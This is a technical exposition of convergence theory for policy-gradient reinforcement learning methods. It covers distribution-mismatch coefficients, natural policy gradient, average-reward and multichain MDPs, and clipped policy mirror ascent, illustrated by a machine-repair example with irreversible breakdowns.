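The actor-critic analyses of Wu and colleagues and of Chen and Zhao guarantee a small gradient, but a poor policy can have a small gradient too. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study when a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. For discounted reward, this depends on how well training covers the states that an optimal policy visits, which they measure with a distribution-mismatch coefficient. The coefficient depends on where training runs start, so it can be small even in an environment with a trap, where a uniform bound on mixing times is impossible.

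### Visits and starts

Let $\nu$ be the distribution from which training draws the first state of each run. The discounted visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d_\nu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid s_0\sim\nu,\pi).$$

If each run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step and a new run then starts from $\nu$, $d_\nu^\pi(s)$ is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in $s$. In the repair example with $r=0$, $\gamma=0.99$ and runs that start with a working machine, the machine is in the working state all the time under "always careful" and about 9 percent of the time under "always fast".

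The starting distribution that matters once training is over may be a different one, $\xi$. The distribution-mismatch coefficient compares the visits of an optimal policy from $\xi$ with the training starts:

$$C=\max_s\frac{d_\xi^{\pi^*}(s)}{\nu(s)}.$$

The distribution-mismatch coefficient is large if an optimal policy spends much of its time in a state where training rarely starts, and infinite if training never starts there.

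### Gradient domination

The derivation begins with the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. Let $Q_\gamma^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The advantage $A_\gamma^\pi(s,a)=Q_\gamma^\pi(s,a)-V_\gamma^\pi(s)$ is the gain or loss from taking $a$ once instead of following $\pi$ right away. Along a run of an optimal policy $\pi^*$, add up the terms

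$$\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V_\gamma^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\gamma^\pi(s_t)\big].$$

All the value terms cancel except $-V_\gamma^\pi(s_0)$, so the expected sum is the difference between the values of the two policies. The expected bracket, given the state and action, is the advantage. Writing $V_\gamma^\pi(\xi)$ for the average value over starts from $\xi$, this gives

$$V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(\xi)-V_\gamma^\pi(\xi)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\xi^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)A_\gamma^\pi(s,a).$$

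Replacing the optimal policy's actions with those of highest advantage cannot lower the right side, which is therefore at most

$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\xi^{\pi^*}(s)\max_a A_\gamma^\pi(s,a).$$

This sum weights states by the optimal policy's visits, whereas the gradient weights them by the current policy's. To change the weights, Agarwal and colleagues multiply and divide by $d_\nu^\pi(s)$ and take out the largest ratio:

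$$\le\;\max_s\frac{d_\xi^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\nu^\pi(s)}\;\cdot\;\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\nu^\pi(s)\max_a A_\gamma^\pi(s,a).$$

The mismatch enters the proof at this point. Taking out the ratio is valid because the advantages in each state average to zero under $\pi$, so the highest one is never negative.

If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the derivative of $V_\gamma^\pi(\nu)$ with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is $d_\nu^\pi(s)Q_\gamma^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$. The factor after the ratio then equals

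$$G=\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\frac{\partial V_\gamma^\pi(\nu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)},$$

the largest first-order improvement from moving toward any other policy. The last step uses $d_\nu^\pi(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$, which holds because the first state of each run already contributes that much. The result is

$$V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(\xi)-V_\gamma^\pi(\xi)\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,G.$$

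Optimization theorists call this kind of inequality gradient domination. If $C$ is finite, the inequality rules out poor policies at which $G$ is zero.

In the repair example with $r=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the value of "always fast" from a working machine is 70.8 below the optimum. If half of the training runs start in each state, $G$ is about 3.25 and the ratio of visits is 21.8. Their product is exactly this shortfall, while the final inequality gives a looser bound of about 650. If all training runs start with a broken machine, the shortfall from a working machine is still 70.8, but $G$ is zero and $C$ is infinite.

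### A bound that grows with the square

Projected gradient ascent takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest valid set of action probabilities. With exact gradients, Agarwal and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum once the number of updates exceeds

$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\,C^2,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The square comes from combining two bounds. Standard optimization results make $G$ shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates, and gradient domination multiplies $G$ by $C$. Halving the shortfall, or making up for a doubled coefficient, therefore takes four times as many updates.

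For the repair example with $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $C=2$, the bound is about $10^{15}$ updates. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward MDPs* (Kumar, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a sharper bound by Lin Xiao of order $|S||A|C^2/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon)$, which still grows with the square of the coefficient.

Softmax policies also have small gradients when they are nearly deterministic, which can slow learning. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent still converges to the optimum if training starts in every state with positive probability, but they give no rate and leave open whether this condition is necessary. Adding a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero yields a convergence rate, again with a factor of $C^2$.

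### A long chain with almost no gradient

A chain of $H+2$ states illustrates why the bound needs some measure of coverage. Training starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and only one of four actions moves the agent toward it. The discount factor is $H/(H+1)$, so rewards about $H$ steps away still count. Agarwal and colleagues consider any policy that gives the right action a probability between 0 and 1/4 in every state, which includes policies close to uniformly random. They prove that the gradient has length at most

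$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^{H/4},$$

although the policy's value is at least $(H+1)/8-(H+1)^2/3^H$ below the optimum. The constants in the theorem require $H$ to be at least about 560. For $H=600$, the gradient is shorter than $10^{-71}$, while the shortfall is at least 75.

In longer chains, the second derivatives and many higher ones are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either. These results assume exact gradients. A learner that estimated gradients from random exploration would almost never reach the reward, so its estimates would usually be zero.

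The chain is consistent with the convergence bound because training starts in a single state and $C$ is infinite. The ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's is finite but grows at least in proportion to $4^H$.

The example also shows that poor coverage is different from irreversible damage, so an infinite mismatch coefficient is not evidence of a trap. Agarwal and colleagues point out that E3, R-MAX and later exploration algorithms learn the chain in a number of steps polynomial in its length. Those algorithms plan routes to poorly explored states, whereas a gradient method that stops when its gradient is small would stop at its first policy.

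### The start distribution as a reset

A small coefficient also does not rule out a trap. With uniform starts in the repair example, $\nu(s)=1/2$ for both states, and since no probability exceeds 1, $C$ is at most 2. This holds for every repair probability, including $r=0$, so the bound of $10^{15}$ updates is the same whether the machine takes two steps to repair or can never be repaired.

The guarantee holds at $r=0$ because the reset starts half of the training runs with a working machine, no matter how earlier runs ended. The environment's own transitions contribute nothing to the guarantee. If each run started in the state where the last one stopped, every run after the first breakdown would start with a broken machine, and the operator's policy for a working machine would never change again, as with an actor-critic method.

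On real equipment, these resets can be expensive. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 92 percent of the runs that start with a working machine break it while the policy is still "always fast". The convergence theorem covers only the number of gradient updates and the quality of the resulting policy, so it does not account for the machines broken during training.

Agarwal and colleagues write that a suitable start distribution "circumvents the issues of strategic exploration", but choosing one can be hard. With uniform starts, $C$ can be as large as the number of states, so for a million states $C^2$ can reach $10^{12}$. To make $C$ much smaller, the starts must be concentrated on the states that an optimal policy visits, which requires some knowledge of that policy and the ability to put the agent in those states.

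Earlier work on approximate dynamic programming used a stricter measure, the concentrability coefficient, which compares the training distribution with the visits of every policy instead of only an optimal one. It is always at least as large as the mismatch coefficient. Agarwal and colleagues note that assuming a finite concentrability coefficient restricts the dynamics of the MDP, a restriction that a finite mismatch coefficient does not require.

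### Natural policy gradient and exact values

Natural policy gradient achieves a much better bound that does not contain the coefficient at all. The ordinary gradient for a state is proportional to how often the current policy visits it, so the learner hardly changes its behavior in rarely visited states. The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary one by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix contains the same visit frequencies, and they cancel. For softmax policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, the update is

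$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,A_\gamma^{\pi_t}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Even-Dar and colleagues' expert algorithms adjust action probabilities in the same way.

With exact gradients and a large enough step size, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}$$

updates are enough, regardless of the number of states or actions. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is 20,000. The proof weights states by the optimal policy's visits throughout and never has to convert them into the current policy's visits, which is the step that introduced the coefficient before.

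This result weakens the case that policy-gradient methods inherently need a bounded coefficient. But the update uses the exact advantage of every action in every state, however rarely the policy visits that state. Agarwal and colleagues exclude only states that no policy can reach from the start distribution. If runs start with a working machine, the working state remains in the problem even when $r=0$ and the current policy breaks the machine almost at once. Someone who knows the model can compute the advantages there, but an operator whose only machine has broken cannot measure them. To assume exact values is therefore already to assume access to every state.

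Agarwal and colleagues' own analysis of estimated values supports this reply. When the learner fits the action values to data, the bound on the shortfall contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{4|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the average squared error due to limited data. The factor $\kappa$ compares how well the optimal policy's visits and the training starts cover the features that describe states and actions. For a table with one entry per state and action, and with first actions chosen uniformly, $\kappa$ is equal to the mismatch coefficient $C$. It is at most 2 in the repair example with uniform starts, and infinite if a working machine matters but training never starts with one.

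When the number of features is small, there is a start distribution that keeps $\kappa$ polynomial in that number, even with infinitely many states. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an advantage over the mismatch coefficient, because the distribution can be chosen without knowing an optimal policy. The learner must still be able to start runs from the chosen states and actions.

### Sampling without the discount weights

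Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, use "mismatch" to mean the difference between two ways of weighting the states that a single policy visits. The gradient of discounted reward requires weighting a state at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, but popular methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) store the states from recent runs and sample from them uniformly. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare how often an optimal policy visits each state with how often training starts there.

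Wang and colleagues prove that, for policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, the unweighted updates still converge to the optimal discounted value. For softmax policies with a unique optimal action in each state, the unweighted updates can converge faster or slower than the weighted ones. Which happens depends on the ratio of an optimal policy's discounted to undiscounted visit frequencies, averaged over states. If this average is below 1, the unweighted updates are eventually faster.

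These results assume that training starts in every state with positive probability. For tasks that continue indefinitely, they also assume that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic. The repair example with $r=0$ shows why the second assumption matters. With uniform starts and discount weights, the gradient at "always fast" clearly points toward careful running. Without the weights, the machine is broken for almost all of a single continuing run, and in the limit the gradient for the working state is zero.

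### Average reward without resets

Under the average-reward criterion, dropping the discount weights is correct, but the same problem appears in the theory itself. Long-run frequencies $\mu^\pi(s)$ replace the discounted visits, and in a unichain MDP they do not depend on the starting state. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (October 2026) explains that this removes the standard way of bounding the mismatch. The lower bound in $d_\nu^\pi(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$ tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and no choice of start distribution can replace it.

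For the repair example, the ratio of the time that "always careful" and "always fast" spend in the working state is

$$\frac{1}{r/(p+r)}=\frac{p+r}{r}.$$

The table shows how this affects the gradient at "always fast" when the first run begins with a working machine. The third column is the average-reward counterpart of $G$.

| Repair probability | Shortfall in gain | First-order improvement | Ratio of time in working state |
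|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.0008 | 0.79 | 0.0063 | 126 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | infinite |

In each row with $r>0$, the improvement multiplied by the ratio equals the shortfall. As repairs become rarer, the policy loses more reward and its gradient indicates less strongly how to improve. At $r=0$ the gradient is zero, even though careful running from the start would have earned 0.8 per step.

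### Convergence proofs for average reward

Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, derive gradient domination for the gain with the constant

$$C_{PL}=\max_{\pi,s}\frac{\mu^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu^\pi(s)}.$$

They write that they do not know whether such a constant is inevitable. The maximum is taken over all policies. Both versions assume that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic, and this assumption makes the constant finite.

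In the original repair example, which does not satisfy the assumption, $C_{PL}$ can be infinite even when repairs are quick. At $r=0.5$ the optimal policy runs the machine fast and spends a sixth of its time in the broken state, which "always careful" never visits. Yet the gradient at "always careful" clearly points toward fast running. The constant overstates the difficulty because it includes a state in which the action makes no difference.

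Kumar and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, the shortfall of projected gradient ascent after $k$ updates is at most of order $C_{PL}^2|S|L/k$ when the constant multiplying $1/k$ is large. Here $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the gain can change with the policy. They had to bound $L$ directly because the corresponding constant for discounted reward grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The whole discounted bound also grows without limit, since Xiao's result still has $(1-\gamma)^4$ in the denominator after it is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to convert discounted value into average reward.

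The bound on $L$ depends on the slowest-mixing policy, so the proof relies on ergodicity both for the smoothness of the gain and for the coverage of states. If running the machine carefully breaks it with probability 0.001, every policy's chain is irreducible and the theorem applies. $C_{PL}$ then rises from about 2 to about 56 as $r$ falls from 0.1 to 0.0008, so its square grows by a factor of about 800, in addition to any change in $L$.

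Lee and Ryu's gradient formula for multichain MDPs adds a term for transient states. They report that Murthy and Srikant (2023) proved global convergence of natural policy gradient assuming irreducibility. According to *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, the shortfall again falls as one over the number of updates. That paper improves the rate for policy mirror descent, a family of methods that includes natural policy gradient. Each policy mirror descent update favors actions with high estimated values but penalizes large changes from the current policy.

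The improved rate depends on the mismatch along the learner's own path,

$$\chi_t=\max_s\frac{\mu^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu^{\pi_t}(s)}.$$

If $\chi_t$ never exceeds $\bar\chi$ and the step size grows by a factor of at least $\bar\chi/(\bar\chi-1)$ per update, each update multiplies the bound on the shortfall by $1-1/\bar\chi$. For the modified machine, halving the bound takes one update when $r=0.1$ and about 39 when $r=0.0008$. In the worst case this rate cannot improve by more than a constant factor, but it is often pessimistic. In experiments on four kinds of environment, including a queue and a car-rental problem, the median mismatch fell to between a tenth and a thousandth of $\bar\chi$ within roughly 20 to 40 updates.

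Errors in the estimated action values leave a remaining shortfall of up to $2(\bar\chi+1)$ times the largest error. With a table of values, the total number of samples is of order

$$\big(|S|\,t_{\text{mix}}^3+|S||A|\,t_{\text{mix}}^2\big)\frac{\bar\chi^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. These samples come from a generative model, so the learner can start from any state at will even though the theorem also assumes ergodicity. A version with features uses a single run, and mixing then has to do the work of the simulator.

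The strongest minorization condition uses one weight $\alpha$ and one distribution $\nu$ for all states and actions. Every policy then satisfies $\mu^\pi(s)\ge\alpha\,\nu(s)$, so if $\nu$ gives every state positive probability, $\bar\chi$ can be set to $1/(\alpha\min_s\nu(s))$. This is the discounted inequality with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\gamma$. Discounted training restarts the run from $\nu$ with probability $1-\gamma$, and under minorization the environment in effect does the same with probability $\alpha$, whatever the agent has done.

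Without irreducibility, the paper needs a separate assumption that $\chi_t$ is bounded. Softmax-type updates keep every action's probability positive, so in the original repair example with $r>0$ each $\chi_t$ is finite, but it can be arbitrarily large. At $r=0.5$, the mismatch is about 830 for an operator who starts by running fast on 0.1 percent of occasions. At $r=0$, every policy that gives all actions positive probability eventually stays in the broken state, while the optimal policy keeps a working machine working, so the mismatch is infinite from the first update.

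## Policy gradients without an ergodicity assumption

Kumar and colleagues assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, so the mismatch between an optimal policy and the current one stays finite. In February 2026, Lee and Ryu proved convergence of a policy-gradient method for multichain MDPs, in which an action can be irreversible. They keep the mismatch finite by comparing the learner only with positive policies, which give every action a nonzero probability. This comparison works well if the agent faces a dangerous choice once, but the resulting guarantee can be vacuous if the agent faces that choice at every step.

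### One classification for all positive policies

Which states are recurrent usually depends on the policy. In the repair example with $r=0$, the working state is recurrent under "always careful" but transient under any policy that sometimes runs the machine fast. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, showed that all positive policies nevertheless agree on the classification. The proof is short:

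1. A positive policy takes every action sometimes, so its chain can move from $s$ to $s'$ in one step exactly when some action can. The policy affects how likely the move is, but not whether it is possible.
2. All positive policies therefore have the same graph of possible transitions, and this graph determines which states can reach each other.
3. The graph also determines which groups of mutually reachable states the chain can leave. In a finite chain, the states in such a group are transient if there is a way out and recurrent if there is none.

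All positive policies in an MDP thus share the same set $\mathcal T$ of transient states and the same recurrent classes. No action leads out of a recurrent class, since a positive policy would sometimes take that action and leave. For example, when $r=0$, the broken state is the only recurrent state under every softmax policy, no matter how rarely the policy runs the machine fast.

A positive policy's gain depends on how it divides its time within each recurrent class and on its probability of ending up in each class. While the classification of states stays fixed, both change smoothly with the action probabilities, so the gain is continuous on the set of positive policies. The gain can jump when some action's probability reaches zero.

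### Two terms in the gradient

Suppose runs start from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every state a positive probability, and let $J_\mu^\pi$ be the average gain over these starts. For a positive policy with parameters $\theta$, Lee and Ryu prove that

$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu^{\pi}=\sum_{s\in\mathcal R}d_\mu^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\sum_{s\in\mathcal T}\delta_\mu^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,PJ^{\pi}(s,a).$$

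Here $\mathcal R$ contains all recurrent states, and $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in $s$. For a transient state this fraction is zero, so the second sum uses the expected total number of visits, $\delta_\mu^\pi(s)$, which is finite. The quantity $PJ^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected gain after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

In a recurrent state, no action affects which recurrent class the agent ends up in, so actions differ only in the head start they give, $Q^\pi(s,a)$. In a transient state, immediate rewards do not affect the long-run average, and an action matters only through the class it leads to. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, describe choosing which class to reach as a "navigation subproblem" that an optimal policy must solve in addition to doing well within each class.

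The proof separates the two tasks. Let $P_*^{\pi'}$ be the matrix whose entries give the long-run fraction of time that policy $\pi'$ spends in each state from each starting state. Because $P_*^{\pi'}J^{\pi'}=J^{\pi'}$, any two positive policies satisfy

$$J^{\pi'}-J^{\pi}=P_*^{\pi'}\big(J^{\pi'}-J^{\pi}\big)+\big(P_*^{\pi'}-I\big)J^{\pi}.$$

The first part on the right compares the gains of the two policies in the classes where $\pi'$ ends up. The second compares where the two policies end up, weighting each class by the gain of $\pi$ there. If the starting state is recurrent, the second part is zero because both policies stay in the same class. This step requires the common classification. Lee and Ryu then express both parts through differences in action probabilities and let $\pi'$ approach $\pi$.

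In a unichain MDP, the expected gain after any action is the same number $c$. The action probabilities in each state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero:

$$\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,PJ^\pi(s,a)=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

The transient term therefore vanishes, leaving the usual policy gradient formula for average reward. The same happens in a weakly communicating MDP, where a policy may have several recurrent classes but a positive policy has only one.

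### A fork

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, to a state with reward 1 forever, or right, to a state with reward 0 forever. A third of the runs start in each of the three states. If the agent goes left with probability $q$, the average gain is $(q+1)/3$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is $1/3$.

The unichain formula gives a derivative of zero because the agent spends a vanishing fraction of its time at the fork, and its actions make no difference in the two end states. A learner that used this formula would never change its choice at the fork, even if it nearly always went right.

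The transient term gives the correct answer. The agent visits the fork once in a third of the runs, so $\delta_\mu^\pi=1/3$. As $q$ increases, the probability of going left rises and that of going right falls at the same rate, so the term is

$$\tfrac13\,(1\cdot1-1\cdot0)=\tfrac13.$$

If the agent can also wait at the fork and does so 90 percent of the time, it visits the fork ten times on average before it leaves. Moving a little probability from right to left then raises the gain ten times as much, and $\delta_\mu^\pi$ is ten times as large.

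### The clipped algorithm

Lee and Ryu use this gradient in a version of policy mirror descent that keeps the probability of every action at or above a floor $\alpha$. They call it $\alpha$-clipped policy mirror ascent. Each update has two steps:

1. Give every action a score $G^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is $Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ in recurrent states and $PJ^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ in transient ones.
2. In each state, choose new action probabilities $p$ that maximize

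$$\eta_k\sum_a G^{\pi_k}(s,a)\,p(a)-D\big(p,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

among those with $p(a)\ge\alpha$ for every action. Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $D$ measures the distance from the current policy.

If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the learner makes the same kind of exponential update as natural policy gradient, then raises to $\alpha$ any probability that would otherwise fall below it and reduces the others to compensate. With exact scores, no update lowers $J_\mu$.

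The convergence proof relies on the floor. Let $C_\alpha$ be the largest ratio between the weights that two clipped policies give to the same state, where a state's weight is its long-run frequency if it is recurrent and its visit count if it is transient. This is a mismatch coefficient for the whole set of clipped policies. It is finite because the weights are positive and change continuously with the policy, and because the floor keeps every action's probability away from zero.

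Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the best clipped policy. With a constant step size $\eta$, the shortfall after $k$ updates is at most

$$J_\mu^{\pi_\alpha}-J_\mu^{\pi_k}\le\frac1{k+1}\left(\frac{D_0}{\eta}+C_\alpha\big(J_\mu^{\pi_\alpha}-J_\mu^{\pi_0}\big)\right),$$

where $D_0$ is the weighted distance between $\pi_\alpha$ and the initial policy. If the step size grows by a factor of at least $C_\alpha/(C_\alpha-1)$ per update, the bound instead shrinks in proportion to $(1-1/C_\alpha)^k$.

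Lee and Ryu note that the faster rate requires knowing $C_\alpha$ to set the step sizes, but this requirement is easy to avoid. For ergodic MDPs, *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* points out that doubling the step size at every update is enough if the rate uses the larger of 2 and the coefficient. Doubling also works here because Lee and Ryu's proof remains valid when a larger number replaces $C_\alpha$.

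### Estimating the scores from samples

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lee and Ryu assume a generative model. The learner must first identify the recurrent states. As in learning from a single trajectory, it waits for a run to leave the transient states and then lists the states it sees. The starting state is recurrent if it appears in this list. The learner repeats the procedure for the states it has not yet classified, which requires restarting from states that a real agent could never return to.

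To estimate the scores, the learner simulates runs from every state and action. An estimate of the gain with error $\varepsilon'$ takes about $1/\varepsilon'^2$ runs of length $1/\varepsilon'$, or $1/\varepsilon'^3$ steps. To estimate an action value, the learner subtracts this gain from the reward at each of about $1/\varepsilon$ steps and adds up the results. The errors in the gain add up too, so the gain has to be accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$. The number of steps needed to evaluate one policy therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$.

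With growing step sizes, the total number of samples is of order

$$\frac{(1+t_\alpha)^3(1+Q_\alpha)^4\,C_\alpha^7B_\alpha^6\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^6},$$

ignoring logarithms and the scale of the rewards. All the constants are maxima over clipped policies: $t_\alpha$ is the expected time to reach a state drawn from the stationary distribution of a recurrent class, $Q_\alpha$ the largest absolute action value and $B_\alpha$ the largest sum of the state weights. With a constant step size, the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ updates, each with scores accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$, and the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^{13}$.

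*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* achieves $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ergodic MDPs and describes the two results as complementary. Its comparison of methods notes that Lee and Ryu's algorithm targets "the best $\alpha$-clipped policy, not the optimum".

### Toll Collector and Frozen Islands

Lee and Ryu tested the algorithm in two small multichain environments. Toll Collector has ten states. Under positive policies, one is transient and the other nine form three recurrent classes. Frozen Islands is an 8-by-8 grid with 32 transient states and two recurrent classes. Each run started from a uniformly random state, the initial policy chose uniformly among the available actions, and the algorithm computed all scores exactly. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a constant step size of 0.1, they ran 60 updates in Toll Collector and 200 in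 Frozen Islands.

For each of the floors 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the policies approached the best clipped policy, and lower floors brought them closer to the true optimum. For Toll Collector, Lee and Ryu also give exact formulas:

$$C_\alpha=\frac{2(1-\alpha^2)}{\alpha(3+\alpha)},\qquad J_\mu^\star-J_\mu^{\pi_\alpha}=\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

where $J_\mu^\star$ is the optimal gain over all policies, which is 1 here. The last column of the table follows from the faster convergence rate, which the experiments did not test.

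| Floor $\alpha$ | Coefficient $C_\alpha$ | Gap to the true optimum | Updates to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.18 | about 4 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 0.020 | about 46 |
| 0.001 | 666 | 0.0020 | about 460 |

A lower floor therefore gives a better final policy but a slower guaranteed rate. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum, $\alpha$ must be about $\varepsilon/2$ or less, which makes $C_\alpha$ about $4/(3\varepsilon)$. The factor $C_\alpha^7$ alone raises the sample bound from order $1/\varepsilon^6$ to order $1/\varepsilon^{13}$. Lee and Ryu acknowledge that their general analysis does not describe how the constants depend on $\alpha$.

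### A benchmark that a broken machine can meet

Lee and Ryu's benchmark is the supremum of the gain over positive policies, $J_{+,\mu}^\star$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the gain of the best clipped policy approaches this value, which may be lower than $J_\mu^\star$. The two values are equal in both experiments and at the fork. There, the best clipped policy goes right with the minimum probability $\alpha$, and because the agent passes the fork only once, the policy's gain from there is $1-\alpha$.

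In the repair example with $r=0$, the operator chooses between careful and fast running at every step. A policy that runs fast with probability $q>0$ breaks the machine after $10/q$ steps on average. Its gain from the working state is 0, while the gain of "always careful" is 0.8:

$$J(\text{working})=\begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if } q=0,\\ 0 & \text{if } q>0.\end{cases}$$

If half of the runs start in each state, $J_\mu^\star$ is 0.4 and $J_{+,\mu}^\star$ is 0. Every positive policy then meets the benchmark exactly, including one that runs the machine fast 99 percent of the time. Both convergence bounds therefore hold from the start.

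The gradient theorem still holds. The working state is transient, and the expected gain after either action is 0, so the transient term is zero. The gain is constant over all positive policies, so no method that relies on its gradient can detect that running the machine at full speed less often is better.

Lee and Ryu had found a similar jump when they studied total reward without discounting. They relate this setting to training language models with one reward at the end of each response. In their example, the optimal policy stays where it is and has value 0, while any positive probability of leaving lowers the value to $-1$. They prove that the best positive policies approach the optimum if rewards are nonnegative and every policy's total reward is finite. The repair example has nonnegative rewards, but "always careful" has an infinite total reward, so their result does not apply.

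For average reward, weak communication removes the gap. In an appendix, Lee and Ryu show that a policy close to an optimal one then has a gain close to the optimum. They get within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum by choosing a floor of at most

$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{4(|\mathcal A|-1)\,\|Q^{\pi^\star}\|_\infty},$$

where the last factor is the largest absolute action value of an optimal policy. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 0.0003 in the repair example with $r=0.1$ and 0.0000025 with $r=0.0008$. The single-trajectory method that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 also uses a floor, but it assumes weak communication and so avoids the gap.

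### Softmax policies and exploration floors

The table shows the best gain the operator can achieve starting from a working machine when the probability of running it fast has a fixed lower bound.

| Floor $\alpha$ | Average steps until a breakdown | Gain, $r=0.1$ | Gain, $r=0.0008$ | Gain, $r=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 |
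| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 |

When $r=0.0008$, lowering the floor eventually recovers almost all of the lost gain, but when $r=0$, no positive floor recovers any of it. A softmax policy has no fixed floor, but it still gives every action positive probability, so its gain is also 0 when $r=0$.

This may seem too harsh on softmax policies, partly because the gain ignores everything that happens before the final breakdown. A softmax policy that runs the machine fast once in a million steps keeps it working for ten million steps on average and collects about 8 million units of reward, compared with 10 units for "always fast". If the owner will retire the machine after 10,000 steps, this policy is nearly as good as "always careful". Discounted value distinguishes between these policies. With $\gamma=0.99$, a working machine is worth 80 under "always careful", 79.2 if the operator runs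 it fast on 0.1 percent of steps, and 73 at 1 percent. But if the discount factor is too low, a policy that destroys the machine can have a higher discounted value than one that preserves it.

An operator could also lower the floor over time. Suppose the probability of fast running at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, and the machine has a 94 percent chance of never breaking. But the operator will try fast running only finitely often, and so may never learn accurately how risky it is. If the probability is $1/t$ instead, the sum is infinite and the machine breaks with probability 1. Lee and Ryu's theorems cover neither schedule, because their benchmark and performance measure are both defined for fixed policies.

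### Policies that rule actions out

Closing the gap requires a learner that can set some action probabilities to exactly zero. Removing the floor from the clipped algorithm is not enough, because the gradient does not move the policy toward "always careful" and the convergence proof requires a finite $C_\alpha$.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* instead uses John Bather's decomposition of the state space. The learner knows in advance which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It finds the sets of mutually reachable states that no action can leave and assigns them to level 0, together with any states that lead there under every policy. It then removes every action that might lead outside the group of remaining states and repeats the procedure on that group to find level 1, and so on.

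With $r=0$, the broken state is at level 0. Once the learner has removed fast running, the working state forms a set of its own at level 1. At the fork, both end states are at level 0.

The decomposition also shows when Lee and Ryu's benchmark is below the optimal gain. Every recurrent class of any policy lies within one of these sets, but a positive policy can settle only in those at level 0, because it eventually takes an action that leaves the others. The benchmark is therefore below the optimal gain exactly when no gain-optimal policy settles only in level-0 sets. The harmless weld causes no gap, but if the weld cuts output by a tenth and $r$ is between 0 and 0.4, the gap starting from an unwelded working machine is 0.08 per step.

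The algorithm learns the best gain within each set using only actions that keep the agent there. It then treats each set as a single state, where the agent can stay and receive that gain or take an action that may lead out of the set. In the repair example, staying is worth 0.8. Trying fast running once and staying if the machine survives is worth $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, so the algorithm chooses to stay. The paper proves that the algorithm's gain estimates converge to the true optimum over all policies and that its policy is gain-optimal after some finite time. Unlike Lee and Ryu's theorems, this result gives no bound on how long that takes.

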